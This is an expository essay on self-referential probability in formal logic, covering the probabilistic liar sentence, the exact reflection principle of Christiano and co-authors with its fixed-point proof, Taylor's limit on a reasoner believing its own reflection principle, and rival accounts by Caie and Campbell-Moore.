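# Approximate self-trust in logical inductors and exact self-referential probability

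## Sentences that mention a reasoner's own probabilities

Self-referential probability, which logicians also call type-free probability, is the probability that a reasoner assigns to sentences that may be about that probability. The subject lies between mathematical logic and the theory of rational belief. A reasoner, human or machine, gives each statement a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and some statements are about those degrees of confidence. Most of these cause no trouble. For example, "my probability for rain tomorrow is above 0.6" is right or wrong, and the reasoner ought to be able to tell which. A few work like the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "this sentence is not true".

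*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) gives an everyday example. Alice is up for promotion, and her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. She is very bad at acting, so she will be promoted if and only if her own probability of being promoted is below one half. Suppose Alice knows all this. If she is confident of being promoted, she has excellent reason to think she won't be, and the reverse holds if she is doubtful. Most of the difficulty comes from assuming that Alice knows her own probability, because whatever it is, she can then work out that she should have settled on a different one.

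### Probabilities over sentences

Probabilities here apply to sentences in a formal language, which has a fixed vocabulary and grammar, rather than to events, as is usual in mathematics. The language must be able to express arithmetic. The usual axioms for the whole numbers are those of Peano arithmetic (PA). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives three rules for probabilities over sentences. No probability is negative, every tautology has probability 1, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.

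A reasoner is coherent if it obeys these rules over all sentences and gives probability 1 to every theorem of its background axioms. A model is an interpretation of the language that makes every sentence true or false. A coherent reasoner in effect spreads a total weight of 1 over the models in which its axioms are true, and its probability for a sentence is the total weight of the models in which that sentence is true.

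*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, a finite calculation proves it, so a coherent reasoner must give it probability 1, the same as 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, the reasoner must give it probability 0. Coherence rules out "about 10%", although that is a sensible answer for someone who has not done the calculation.

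This is logical uncertainty. Unlike the result of a coin toss that fell out of sight, the digit can be found by thinking alone. A bounded reasoner, one with limited time and memory, has this kind of uncertainty about almost everything it has not yet computed. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a program deciding whether to cooperate with another program whose source code it can read. The program may eventually prove what the other will do, but until then it needs some degree of confidence, and coherence does not help it choose one.

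The classic defence of coherence is that an incoherent reasoner will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets on which it loses whatever happens. But avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a requirement for a bounded reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so a reasoner would have to know every logical fact to be completely immune.

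Alice's problem, however, has nothing to do with running out of time. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power faces it as well.

### How a sentence comes to mention itself

In a formal language, arithmetic is enough to recreate Alice's predicament without her peculiar boss. We add a symbol Pr to the language, so that "Pr('φ') < 0.5" says that the reasoner's probability for φ is below 0.5. Here 'φ' stands for the code number of the sentence φ. Kurt Gödel introduced this method of giving every sentence a code number, which allows a claim about numbers to also be a claim about sentences.

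The diagonal lemma then supplies the self-reference. For any formula F(x) with one blank, there is a sentence D such that PA proves

D ↔ F('D').

In words, D is provably equivalent to the claim that D itself has the property F.

The proof uses substitution. Let sub(m, n) be the code of the sentence that results from writing the number n in the blank of the formula with code m. This operation is mechanical, and PA can carry it out. Let c be the code of the formula F(sub(x, x)), and let D be the sentence F(sub(c, c)), which results from writing c in that formula's blank. By the definition of sub, sub(c, c) is the code of D, so D attributes F to its own code. The same construction works in English: "has a probability below one half when written after its own quotation" has a probability below one half when written after its own quotation. This sentence is about itself because writing the quoted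 phrase after its own quotation produces the same sentence.

The diagonal lemma was applied to truth before it was applied to probability. Suppose the language had a formula True(x) such that True('φ') ↔ φ held for every sentence φ. Applying the lemma to ¬True(x) gives a sentence G equivalent to ¬True('G'). By the supposition, G is also equivalent to True('G'), which is a contradiction. This proves Tarski's theorem that a consistent theory in a language of this kind cannot define truth for that same language.

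In a blog post about work by Paul Christiano and three co-authors, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the foundations of AI, reviewed the usual responses to the liar paradox. One is to discuss truth only from a separate, higher language. Another is to let the liar sentence be neither true nor false, but then many ordinary self-referential claims also lose their truth values, and the language cannot specify which ones. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) reported a different solution, in which a language that cannot contain its own truth predicate can still contain its own probability function, if that function meets a slightly relaxed standard of self-description.

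### The liar at one half

Apply the diagonal lemma to "Pr(x) < 0.5". The result is a sentence L for which PA proves

L ↔ Pr('L') < 0.5.

This is a probabilistic liar, a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner gives it a probability below some threshold, here 0.5. It has the same structure as the example of Alice's promotion, except that no boss is involved.

L is not contradictory on its own. A coherent reasoner can give L probability 0.3, as long as it also gives 0.3 to "Pr('L') < 0.5", since the two are provably equivalent. But this reasoner misjudges its own probabilities, because it is 70% confident that its probability for L is at least 0.5, when it is actually 0.3.

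A reasoner might also be required to know its own probabilities exactly. For any sentence and any threshold r, it would have to be certain whether its probability for the sentence is at least r or below r, and be right. No coherent reasoner can do this for every sentence, and Campbell-Moore's proof of this applies the requirement only to the sentence L.

Suppose P(L), the reasoner's actual probability for L, is at least 0.5. The reasoner is then certain that Pr('L') ≥ 0.5, so it gives probability 0 to Pr('L') < 0.5. Since L is equivalent to Pr('L') < 0.5, P(L) is also 0, which contradicts the assumption.

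If P(L) is instead below 0.5, then the reasoner is certain that Pr('L') < 0.5, which is equivalent to L. So P(L) is 1, which is not below 0.5.

These two cases cover every possible value. The argument uses only two properties of coherence, that provably equivalent sentences get the same probability and that the negation of a certainty gets 0. It doesn't depend on computing power, so more time to think would not help the reasoner. The same argument works for any threshold above 0 and up to 1, not just one half.

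In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) derive a contradiction at threshold 1 from the seemingly weaker principle that if a sentence has probability 1, then the claim that it does also has probability 1. They add this principle as an axiom to a basic system of probability rules, one of which gives probability 1 to anything the system proves. As they note, the contradiction arises because that rule also applies to the new axiom. Their argument does not rule out a reasoner for whom the principle holds without being an axiom.

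One response is to ban sentences like L. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) considers two ways to do this. The first is a hierarchy of languages, each of which can describe the probabilities only of sentences in lower languages. The second treats "the probability that" as a piece of grammar like "not", which attaches to sentences themselves rather than to their names. Both bans work, but neither language can easily express "Annie is certain that Billy has some degree of belief other than 0 or 1", because that claim ranges over all of Billy's sentences at once.

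Self-reference also arises by accident. Campbell-Moore imagines a candidate who, one day during a campaign, expresses a low opinion of whatever the future Prime Minister says that day, and who then wins the election. No rule of grammar could have identified the remark as self-referential in advance, because that depended on who won.

Another response, from the philosophers Andy Egan and Adam Elga, is that a rational person in Alice's position should never come to believe the rule connecting her confidence to her promotion. Even if this works for Alice, it fails for L, where the rule is a theorem of arithmetic that a coherent reasoner must believe. Others have taken the refutation as a reason to doubt that rational belief must be coherent. If we keep both coherence and expressive languages, a reasoner's knowledge of its own probabilities cannot always be exact.

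### Three different demands

The refutation concerns a reasoner's current beliefs about its own current beliefs. This topic is easy to confuse with two others, and a result about one of the three often doesn't apply to the rest.

*Knowing one's current probabilities* is introspection, the demand that L refutes in its exact form.

*Trusting one's later probabilities*, called "self-trust" from here on, means expecting one's later beliefs to be right, so that learning one will later believe a sentence strongly is a reason to believe it now. A person can lack self-trust even if she knows precisely what she thinks tonight, because she may expect to think worse tomorrow after no sleep. Bas van Fraassen's 1984 reflection principle is the best-known philosophical version of this requirement, and Campbell-Moore shows that a plausible form of it also fails. In that form, a reasoner's current probability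 for a sentence should be at least 0.5 given that its later probability will be at least 0.5, and below 0.5 given that its later probability will be below 0.5.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a liar sentence about a reasoner's future probability, "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". Suppose the threshold is 50% instead. Given that tomorrow's probability will be below 0.5, the claim is true, so its conditional probability is 1, but self-trust requires less than 0.5. Given that tomorrow's probability will be 0.5 or more, the claim is false, so its conditional probability is 0. The reasoner would therefore be wrong to defer to its later self on this claim, even if that later self is working perfectly.

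*Trusting that one's whole method is sound* is harder still. It means endorsing whatever results the method produces, and logicians knew the limits of such trust long before anyone tried it with probabilities. By Löb's theorem, which Levine states for PA, if PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ", then PA already proves φ. So if PA could prove that implication for every sentence, it would prove every sentence, including contradictions. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that PA is inconsistent if it proves its own consistency, is the special case in which φ is a contradiction.

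Replacing truth with probability 1, a weaker notion, helps less than one would like. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that no consistent extension of their basic system can prove that everything it proves has probability 1. Suppose an extension does prove the statement "everything this system proves has probability 1". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence K equivalent to "the system proves K, and K does not have probability 1", so the system can use that statement to refute K. By the rule that proved sentences get probability 1, the system then proves that K has probability 0 and, using the statement again, that K is unprovable in the system. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a proof that K is unprovable gives a proof of the system's own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the system is therefore inconsistent.

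The Alignment Forum post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* gives a related limit. A reasoner can be certain that it is coherent and can in fact describe its own probabilities well. But it cannot assign positive probability to the statement, expressed in its own language, that it is coherent and satisfies a general principle of accurate self-description.

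### Reasoners inside the world they model

A reasoner that is part of the world it models meets the same structure as L, even though probably nobody would ask it about L in those words. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents whose hypotheses are whole candidate worlds. If the real world contains agents that use the same predictor, then the predictor's hypotheses must include worlds that contain the predictor itself, or none of them will be true. It is not obvious that any predictor can meet this requirement consistently.

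*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions ordinary programs cannot. A reflective oracle answers whether a program's chance of outputting 1 is above or below a given threshold, where the program may itself consult the oracle. When the chance equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle needs that freedom to handle a program that queries whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 1 only if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never outputs 1, so the answer is wrong. If it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is also wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program's chance of outputting 1 is exactly one half, and a random answer is legitimate. This program is a version of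 L, with a consistent answer at the threshold.

A reasoner that gives L probability 0.5, but knows that figure only to within a tiny margin, cannot tell which side of 0.5 it is on, so neither case of the refutation works. There are two well-developed ways to limit a reasoner's self-knowledge like this. The exact view keeps the ideal coherent reasoner and weakens introspection to the exact reflection principle, which requires certainty only about open intervals that contain the true probability. The bounded view replaces the ideal reasoner with a logical inductor, a computable process that revises its probabilities day by day and whose errors about its own probabilities shrink to zero.

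Designers of AI systems that must reason about themselves need to know whether the logical inductor makes the exact model unnecessary. Perhaps bounded guarantees are enough, since any system that gets built will also be bounded. Perhaps designers still need the exact model, because errors that eventually vanish may be large when accuracy matters, or because they need a fixed standard for judging the approximation. Or neither may be enough, if a system that acts on its beliefs needs a kind of self-trust that neither theory provides. The answer could well differ between knowing one's current probabilities, trusting one's later ones and trusting the method as a whole.

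## The exact view: one probability assignment that describes itself

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that a coherent reasoner can know each of its own probabilities to any precision short of perfect. For example, it can be certain, and right, that its probability for a sentence lies within a billionth of some number. This holds for every sentence, including the probabilistic liar L.

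According to Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano brought the idea of using a fixed-point theorem to a week-long workshop, and the four of them spent the week proving that one version after another couldn't work. A day after the workshop was scheduled to end, they found one that worked. They wanted an AI that could trust rewritten versions of itself, but the theorem is pure logic and involves no agents.

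### The exact reflection principle

The construction starts with a consistent base theory T, such as PA or the standard axioms of set theory, in a language with no symbol for probability. We then add the symbol Pr to the language, as before. The reasoner's actual assignment, P, gives a probability to every sentence of the extended language, including those that contain Pr.

The exact reflection principle says that for every such sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

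if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr('φ') < b) = 1.

If the reasoner's probability for rain is 0.62, the reasoner is certain that this probability lies between 0.6 and 0.7, between 0.619 and 0.621, and so on. The intervals may extend below 0 or above 1, so a probability of exactly 1 lies between 0.999 and 2.

The theorem is that some coherent P gives probability 1 to every axiom of T and satisfies this principle. An early draft stated it only for sentences φ without the symbol Pr. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that this version was trivial, because an assignment using only 0 and 1 would satisfy it. The proof already covered the whole extended language, where L rules out any such assignment, so only the statement needed correcting.

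The principle runs in one direction, from the reasoner's actual probabilities to its beliefs about them. Coherence supplies most of the other direction:

if P(a ≤ Pr('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

To see why, suppose P(φ) were above b. It would then lie between b and 2, so the reasoner would be certain that Pr('φ') is above b and would give probability 0 to its being b or less. The case below a works the same way. So if the reasoner assigns even a one-in-a-million chance to its probability for rain being between 0.6 and 0.7, inclusive, then the probability is in that range. A chance that small wouldn't ordinarily settle a question, but it does here because the reasoner has no real doubt about where its probabilities lie, except at the boundaries.

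The intervals have to be open, meaning that they exclude their endpoints. Suppose the principle also held for closed intervals and P(L) = 0.5. Then P(L) is in the closed interval from 0.5 to 0.7, so the reasoner is certain that Pr('L') is at least 0.5. That makes L false, so P(L) is 0, not 0.5. Every other value for P(L) already fails with open intervals, so no value would be left. In the discussion under the announcement, one author reported that they had tried closed intervals a fair bit, without success. Another comment compared the restriction to programmers' habit of not relying on exact comparisons between decimal numbers stored in a computer.

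### Why such an assignment exists

The proof searches among all the coherent assignments that give T probability 1. Call these the candidates.

Any candidate P has an accurate description in the extended language. For each sentence φ, the description contains every claim of the form a < Pr('φ') < b for which P(φ) lies strictly between a and b. Let f(P) be the set of all candidates that give probability 1 to every claim in this description. All members of f(P) describe P correctly, but most of them don't describe themselves correctly. P satisfies the exact reflection principle if and only if it belongs to f(P), so the task is to find such a candidate, called a fixed point of f.

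Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to maps like this one, which send each point to a set of points. It guarantees a fixed point if the space is non-empty, compact and convex, each set f(P) is non-empty and convex, and the graph of f is closed, which means roughly that membership in f(P) is preserved under limits. Kakutani's original theorem covers only finite-dimensional spaces. The space of candidates has one dimension for every sentence, so the proof needs a later extension to infinitely many dimensions.

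The space is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate. This holds because a coherent assignment amounts to a distribution of weight over models, and the average of two such distributions is another one. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains where the weights come from. A random procedure goes through all the sentences in some order and at each step adds either the sentence or its negation, with the probabilities that P gives conditional on what has already been added. The result is a complete, consistent theory, and the chance that it contains φ is exactly P(φ).

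Compactness here means that any infinite sequence of candidates has a subsequence whose probabilities converge for every sentence, and that the limit is also a candidate. Some subsequence converges for the first sentence, some subsequence of that one also converges for the second, and so on. The limit is coherent because each rule of coherence is an equation about a few sentences, and an equation that holds for every member of a sequence also holds in the limit. At least one candidate exists because T is consistent and so has a model. Pr can have any interpretation in that model, and giving probability 1 to every sentence true in the model and 0 to the rest produces a candidate.

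The proof also requires each f(P) to have a member, meaning that at least one assignment describes P correctly. Any finite part of P's description only requires finitely many of Pr's values to lie in certain open intervals, and rational numbers chosen from those intervals satisfy it. The axioms of T never mention Pr, so they can't conflict with this choice. By the compactness theorem, a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it does. So T together with the whole description of P has a model, and the assignment that gives probability 1 to every sentence true in that model belongs to f(P).

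Each f(P) is also convex, since if two candidates are both certain of P's description then so is any average of them.

To show that the graph is closed, suppose that candidates P₁, P₂, ... converge to P and that Q₁, Q₂, ... converge to Q, where each Qₙ describes Pₙ correctly. We need to show that Q describes P correctly. If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, then from some point on Pₙ(φ) is too, so Qₙ gives probability 1 to a < Pr('φ') < b, and so does the limit Q. This step fails for closed intervals. If Pₙ(φ) increases to 0.5 while staying below it, then P(φ) = 0.5 is in the closed interval from 0.5 to 0.7 but no Pₙ(φ) is, so no Qₙ has to give probability 1 to Pr('φ') ≥ 0.5.

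Kakutani's theorem now applies and gives a P that belongs to f(P).

The liar shows how this works. Consider a graph with P(L) on the horizontal axis and, above each value, the probabilities that members of f(P) can give to L. If P(L) is below 0.5, every member of f(P) is certain that Pr('L') is below 0.5, so they all give L probability 1. If P(L) is above 0.5, they all give L probability 0. At exactly 0.5, members of f(P) need only be certain that Pr('L') lies in every open interval around 0.5, so they can give L any probability from 0 to 1. The graph therefore runs along the top, drops straight down at 0.5 and continues along the bottom. A fixed point is a place where the graph meets the diagonal, which happens halfway down the drop. If a reasoner knew its own probabilities exactly, its graph would jump from 1 to 0 without the vertical line between them, and could miss the diagonal.

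The proof relied on T's axioms not mentioning Pr. This is slightly awkward because PA includes mathematical induction, which one would like to use on statements about probabilities as well. A commenter suggested instead requiring that T be consistent with the description of every coherent P. PA meets this requirement if its axioms are interpreted as being about the ordinary whole numbers, where induction holds for every property, however it is expressed.

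### Why the proof provides no algorithm

Kakutani's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a way to find it. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* explains why no program can compute a coherent distribution over PA to any desired accuracy. Suppose a program could compute such a P. We could run it on each sentence until its estimate was accurate enough to rule out either 0 or 1 as the final value. A theorem has probability 1, so the program could only rule out 0, and for a sentence that PA refutes it could only rule out 1. The program would therefore sort all sentences into two groups, with every theorem in one and every refutable sentence in the other, which no program can do.

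The exact model is one step away from being computable, which matters because a designer may want to approximate it. In the same post on limit-computable distributions, Sam Eisenstat and a co-author construct an assignment that satisfies the reflection principle and that a program could compute if it had an oracle for the halting problem, a device that determines whether any given program ever stops. Equivalently, an ordinary program could keep revising its guess for each probability, and the guesses would eventually stay within any given margin of the correct value, though nobody could tell when they had reached that point.

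Their assignment also has an explicit definition in arithmetic, whereas Pr in the 2013 theorem is a bare symbol. This is a problem because T may now prove things about the values the definition gives. Some candidates' descriptions would then contradict T, and f would send those candidates to the empty set. Eisenstat and the co-author avoid this by beginning the definition with a search for any proof from T that rules out some finite pattern of values. If the search finds one, the definition outputs the values that the proof ruled out. T could then prove, by following the computation, that the definition outputs those values, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it can't rule out any finite pattern, and the existence proof works. The drawback is that T proves very little about the reasoner's probabilities, which, as they concede, weakens the main use an agent might have for the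 definition.

Stronger ideals are much harder to achieve. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) concerns a kind of probability introduced by the logicians Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, in which the vocabulary of arithmetic has the same interpretation in every model. No formula of arithmetic can define such a probability, because the formula would then also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The exact model avoids this because it requires certainty only about theorems, and its models do not all contain the same numbers.

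### How the reasoner can be undecided about L

P(L) has to be exactly 0.5, because that is the only place where the liar's graph meets the diagonal. By the reflection principle, the reasoner is then certain that Pr('L') is between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and likewise for every rational margin. But L is equivalent to the claim that Pr('L') is below 0.5, so the reasoner also gives this claim probability 0.5 and can't tell whether it is true.

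This would be impossible if Pr('L') were an ordinary real number, because the only real number within every rational distance of 0.5 is 0.5 itself. But the reasoner spreads its weight over many models, and Pr('L') can take a different value in each. For each rational margin, the models in which Pr('L') differs from 0.5 by more than that margin have total weight zero. There are only as many rational margins as there are whole numbers, so all these models together still have weight zero. The remaining models carry all the weight, and in them Pr('L') is within every rational distance of 0.5. In half of them by weight, Pr('L') is also less than 0.5, so it must fall short by an infinitesimal, a quantity greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n.

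Models like this are called nonstandard, and no set of axioms in a first-order language such as PA's can exclude them. We can add to T a new name d, along with the claims that d is greater than zero, less than 1/2, less than 1/3 and so on. Any finite number of these claims can be true together with T, so the compactness theorem again gives a model of T in which they are all true.

The threshold needn't be one half. Yudkowsky's example in the announcement is "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The reasoner assigns it probability exactly 0.3 and is certain that this probability is above 0.2999 and below 0.30001. It gives about a 30% chance that the probability is slightly below the threshold and a 70% chance that it is slightly above or exactly on it. In general, a liar sentence with a rational threshold p gets probability p, and the reasoner assigns probability p to its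 being below the threshold and 1 − p to its being at or above it.

At threshold 1, all the probability falls on one side of the split. Let H be a sentence equivalent to Pr('H') < 1. If P(H) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain that Pr('H') is below some number less than 1, so it would be certain of H, contradicting P(H) < 1. So P(H) = 1. But since H is equivalent to Pr('H') < 1, the reasoner is then also certain that Pr('H') < 1, which is false. The exact model allows certainty about a false claim, provided that the claim is wrong by less than any positive rational amount.

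A commenter on the announcement noticed that this kind of sentence also prevents any single model from having positive weight. Suppose φ has probability w. Choose a rational p close to w/2, and let S be a sentence equivalent to "φ, and my probability for S is below p". By the usual argument, S has probability exactly p, so it divides φ into two parts of roughly equal weight. Each part can be divided again, without end. An exact reasoner can therefore never narrow the possibilities down to one complete description of the world that includes its own probabilities.

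### The case for exactness

Before 2013 it was reasonable to suspect that no coherent standard of self-knowledge existed for a language that can express L. The simplest standard, knowing every probability exactly, is contradictory, and some other sentence might have shown that a slightly weaker standard was contradictory too. The theorem rules this out for the exact reflection principle, and it covers every sentence of the language at once.

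The principle also applies to each sentence individually. An ideal reasoner should assign L probability 0.5, regardless of how it does on a longer list of similar sentences. The principle doesn't refer to time, and the assignment satisfies it with no initial period in which the reasoner may be badly wrong about itself. A logical inductor's guarantees are weaker in both respects because they concern long-run behavior.

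I think the strongest argument for the theorem's value holds even though nobody can build an exact reasoner, because an approximation has to approximate something. Without the theorem, a computable reasoner whose probability for L hovered around 0.5 might look confused. The theorem shows that 0.5 is the right answer, and that being unsure which side of 0.5 one's probability falls on is part of that answer. It also shows that a reasoner has to give up very little. The excerpt that MIRI published makes this point, arguing that in practice most meaningful claims need a probabilistic treatment anyway.

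The principle is an incomplete specification, though. The opposite of the liar is a sentence equivalent to "my probability for this sentence is at least 0.5". One exact model gives it probability 1 and another gives it 0, and both describe themselves correctly. The existence proof still works if the candidates are restricted from the start to those that give the sentence probability 1, because a correct description of any of these implies the sentence, so f never leads outside the restricted set. The same argument works for 0. An exact model can also give any probability to an ordinary mathematical claim that T can't settle. So the principle specifies how a reasoner's beliefs about its probabilities should fit those probabilities, but leaves many of the probabilities themselves open. Rival exact models, which use ranges of probabilities or sequences of revised assignments, treat these cases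 differently.

### What the exact reasoner cannot believe about itself

There is a more serious objection, which concerns what the reasoner can believe about its own reliability. So far, the reflection principle has been a fact about the reasoner, stated from the outside in ordinary mathematical language. In this role it is the outer reflection principle. The reasoner is certain of each particular consequence, such as 0.61 < Pr('rain') < 0.63, but this is different from being certain of the general rule. The general rule is also a sentence of the extended language:

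for all φ, a and b, if a < Pr('φ') < b, then Pr('a < Pr('φ') < b') = 1.

This is the inner reflection principle. One might hope that a reasoner satisfying the outer principle could believe the inner one, or at least consider it possible.

Jessica Taylor proved that a coherent reasoner that satisfies the outer principle can't assign any positive probability to the inner principle and Pr's coherence together. This is the stronger limit mentioned earlier. A previous proof had shown only that such a reasoner can't be certain of the inner principle. Taylor's argument uses one self-referential sentence twice, first inside the reasoner's language and then outside it, and the liar H with threshold 1 works as that sentence.

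Let R be the sentence "Pr is coherent and the inner reflection principle holds". We first show inside the language that R implies that H is false. Assume R, and suppose that Pr('H') is less than 1. Since Pr is coherent, Pr('H') isn't negative, so it lies strictly between −1 and 1. By the inner principle, Pr assigns probability 1 to the claim that Pr('H') lies there. That claim provably implies H, because H is equivalent to Pr('H') < 1. So Pr('H') = 1 by coherence, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore R implies that Pr('H') is 1, and so that H is false.

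The outer principle forces P(H) = 1, as shown above, so the negation of H has probability 0. R implies that negation, and a coherent reasoner can't assign a sentence a higher probability than any of its consequences, so P(R) = 0.

An exact reasoner can also be certain of its own coherence, in which case it must give the inner principle probability 0. It then satisfies the reflection principle but is certain that it doesn't. The failure it believes in is infinitesimal. In its models, Pr('H') is infinitesimally less than 1. The probability of the claim that Pr('H') is less than 1 is also infinitesimally less than 1, but the inner principle requires that probability to be exactly 1.

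Taylor also reports that a coherent reasoner can be certain of both its coherence and the inner principle if it is allowed to violate the outer one. For example, such a reasoner is certain of R, so it is certain that it gives H probability 1, but it actually gives H probability 0.

How much does this take away from the case for exactness? The theorem's guarantee for individual sentences is untouched. In fact the reasoner can go some way towards the inner principle, one sentence at a time, if the principle has a little slack. Pick any φ, a and b, and any small rational margin ε. The exact reasoner is certain that

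if a < Pr('φ') < b, then Pr('a − ε < Pr('φ') < b + ε') > 1 − ε.

Suppose instead that the reasoner gave positive probability to this being false. It would then give positive probability to Pr('φ') lying between a and b, so P(φ) would lie from a to b, by the converse derived earlier. P(φ) would then be strictly inside the widened interval, and the reasoner would be certain of this. By the outer principle again, the reasoner would also be certain that it gives this claim a probability above 1 − ε. It would therefore give the failure probability zero, which contradicts the assumption.

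The reasoner lacks the step from all of these separate certainties to a belief about its sentences in general. Whether it could believe a general principle with slack seems unsettled. Researchers who discussed the problem suspected that a more elaborate liar sentence rules this out when the slack is small enough, but they weren't sure their argument covered exactly this principle.

The gap matters because Taylor had hoped the reasoner could give its own reflection principle some positive probability, however small. It could then condition on the principle, adopting the probabilities it would have if the principle were true, and repeat the process to gain more reflective power each time. But a reasoner can't condition on a principle to which it gives probability 0, because conditioning divides by that probability. A designer can still use the exact model as an outside standard for judging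 a reasoner's self-knowledge, but a reasoner that meets the standard can't come to believe, through learning, that it is a coherent reasoner that meets it.

A weaker standard avoids the problem by requiring the reasoner to be right only on average. The value it expects its probability for a sentence to have must equal the actual value, but it need not place that probability in every interval around the actual value. A later construction, again using Kakutani's theorem, gives a reasoner that meets a standard of this kind and is certain that it does. However, such a standard would let a reasoner give L probability 0.4 while believing that its probability for L is either 0.1, with a 40% chance, or 0.6, with a 60% chance. The average is 0.4, as the standard requires, and the chance that the probability is below 0.5 is also 0.4, as coherence requires. Yet this reasoner is certain that its probability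 for L differs from 0.4 by at least 0.2.

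## Other exact models: probability ranges, revision sequences and axioms

The 2013 theorem keeps coherence but allows the reasoner's knowledge of itself to be slightly imprecise. In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), the philosopher Michael Caie argued that the reasoner should give up coherence instead, at least for sentences like the probabilistic liar L, which is true exactly when the reasoner's probability for it is below 0.5.

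### Caie's case for incoherence

Caie argues against a common accuracy-based argument for coherence. The argument measures accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a reasoner's probability for each sentence on a list and that sentence's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a better score whichever sentences are true.

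But some of these outcomes can't occur, because the truth of L depends on the probability the reasoner gives it. Caie therefore thinks the reasoner should consider only the score it would actually get. Campbell-Moore works through this case in her thesis. Suppose the reasoner gives L probability x and its negation probability y. If x is at least 0.5, L is false, and the score is the average of x² and (1 − y)². Its minimum is 0.125, when x = 0.5 and y = 1. If x is below 0.5, L is true, and the score is the average of (1 − x)² and y². With y = 0, this score approaches 0.125 as x approaches 0.5 but never reaches it.

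The reasoner therefore scores best by giving L probability 0.5 and its negation probability 1. These add up to 1.5, but coherence requires them to add up to 1. The best coherent choice is 0.5 for both, as in the exact model, and its score of 0.25 is twice as bad. The incoherent choice makes some sense, because giving L probability 0.5 makes L false, so the reasoner can be certain of the negation.

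According to the abstract of Campbell-Moore's 2015 reply, Caie's way of measuring accuracy conflicts with Dutch book considerations, yields recommendations that depend on the scoring rule, and makes introspection fail as well. The last point matters because Caie had also used the clash between coherence and introspection as evidence against coherence.

Her thesis explains why the criterion leads to such odd requirements. We can plot the reasoner's probabilities for a sentence and its negation as a point in a square. One corner scores perfectly if the sentence is true, and the opposite corner scores perfectly if it is false. The diagonal lemma gives us a sentence that is true exactly when the point lies in some region we choose. If we choose a region that makes the sentence false whenever the point is near the first corner and true whenever it is near the second, the point can never be near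 the corner that scores perfectly, and the shape of the region determines which point scores best. For some regions, the criterion requires a reasoner to give different probabilities to logically equivalent sentences, or even negative probabilities.

Betting doesn't single out a good probability for L either. If the reasoner's probability x is below 0.5, L is true, so a bookmaker can pay the reasoner x dollars for a bet that returns one dollar if L is true, and gain 1 − x dollars. If x is at least 0.5, L is false, so the bookmaker can sell the reasoner the same bet and keep the x dollars. The reasoner loses at least 50 cents whatever x is. Campbell-Moore concludes that in a case like this the reasoner shouldn't bet at the odds its probabilities suggest.

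She also proposes a different test of accuracy, in which the reasoner uses its current probabilities to estimate how accurate any given set of probabilities would be. A set is good if the estimates made with it rank it as the most accurate. This seems closer to what we want from a standard of belief than Caie's criterion, which treats having a belief as an action with consequences. Under his criterion, a reasoner could adopt a probability partly because doing so makes the sentence easier to be right about.

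In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) argues that a rational person should suspend judgment about the probabilistic liar, L. Campbell-Moore's main construction also leaves L without a definite probability.

### Building up probabilities in stages

Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth starts with no truth values and assigns them to sentences step by step, but it never assigns one to the liar sentence. Campbell-Moore's 2015 paper applies the same approach to probability.

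Her setting is a collection of possible worlds. Each world has a truth value for every sentence that doesn't mention truth or probability, and a distribution of weight over all the worlds, which represents what the reasoner believes if that world is real. Her example is an urn of 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the reasoner only whether it is yellow. There is one world for each colour. In the yellow world the reasoner puts all its weight on the yellow world, and in the other two it puts half on the blue world and half on the red.

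A procedure then works in stages, accepting some sentences at each world, rejecting others and leaving the rest open. All sentences start open. The first stage handles sentences that don't mention truth or probability, so it accepts "the ball is blue" at the blue world and rejects it at the other two. The second stage accepts "my probability for blue is 1/2" at the blue and red worlds, because half the weight there is on a world where the procedure has already accepted "the ball is blue". The third stage accepts "I am certain that my probability for blue is 1/2", and so on.

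The procedure accepts Pr('φ') ≥ r at a world once the worlds where it has accepted φ have a total weight of at least r. It rejects the claim once the worlds where it has rejected φ have a total weight of more than 1 − r, because the remaining worlds then have a total weight of less than r. Suppose three worlds have a third of the weight each, and the procedure has accepted φ at one, rejected it at another and left it open at the last. It then accepts that the probability is at least 0.3 and rejects the claim that it is at least 0.7. It leaves "at least 0.5" open, because the probability would be 2/3 if it accepted φ at the last world and 1/3 if it rejected φ there.

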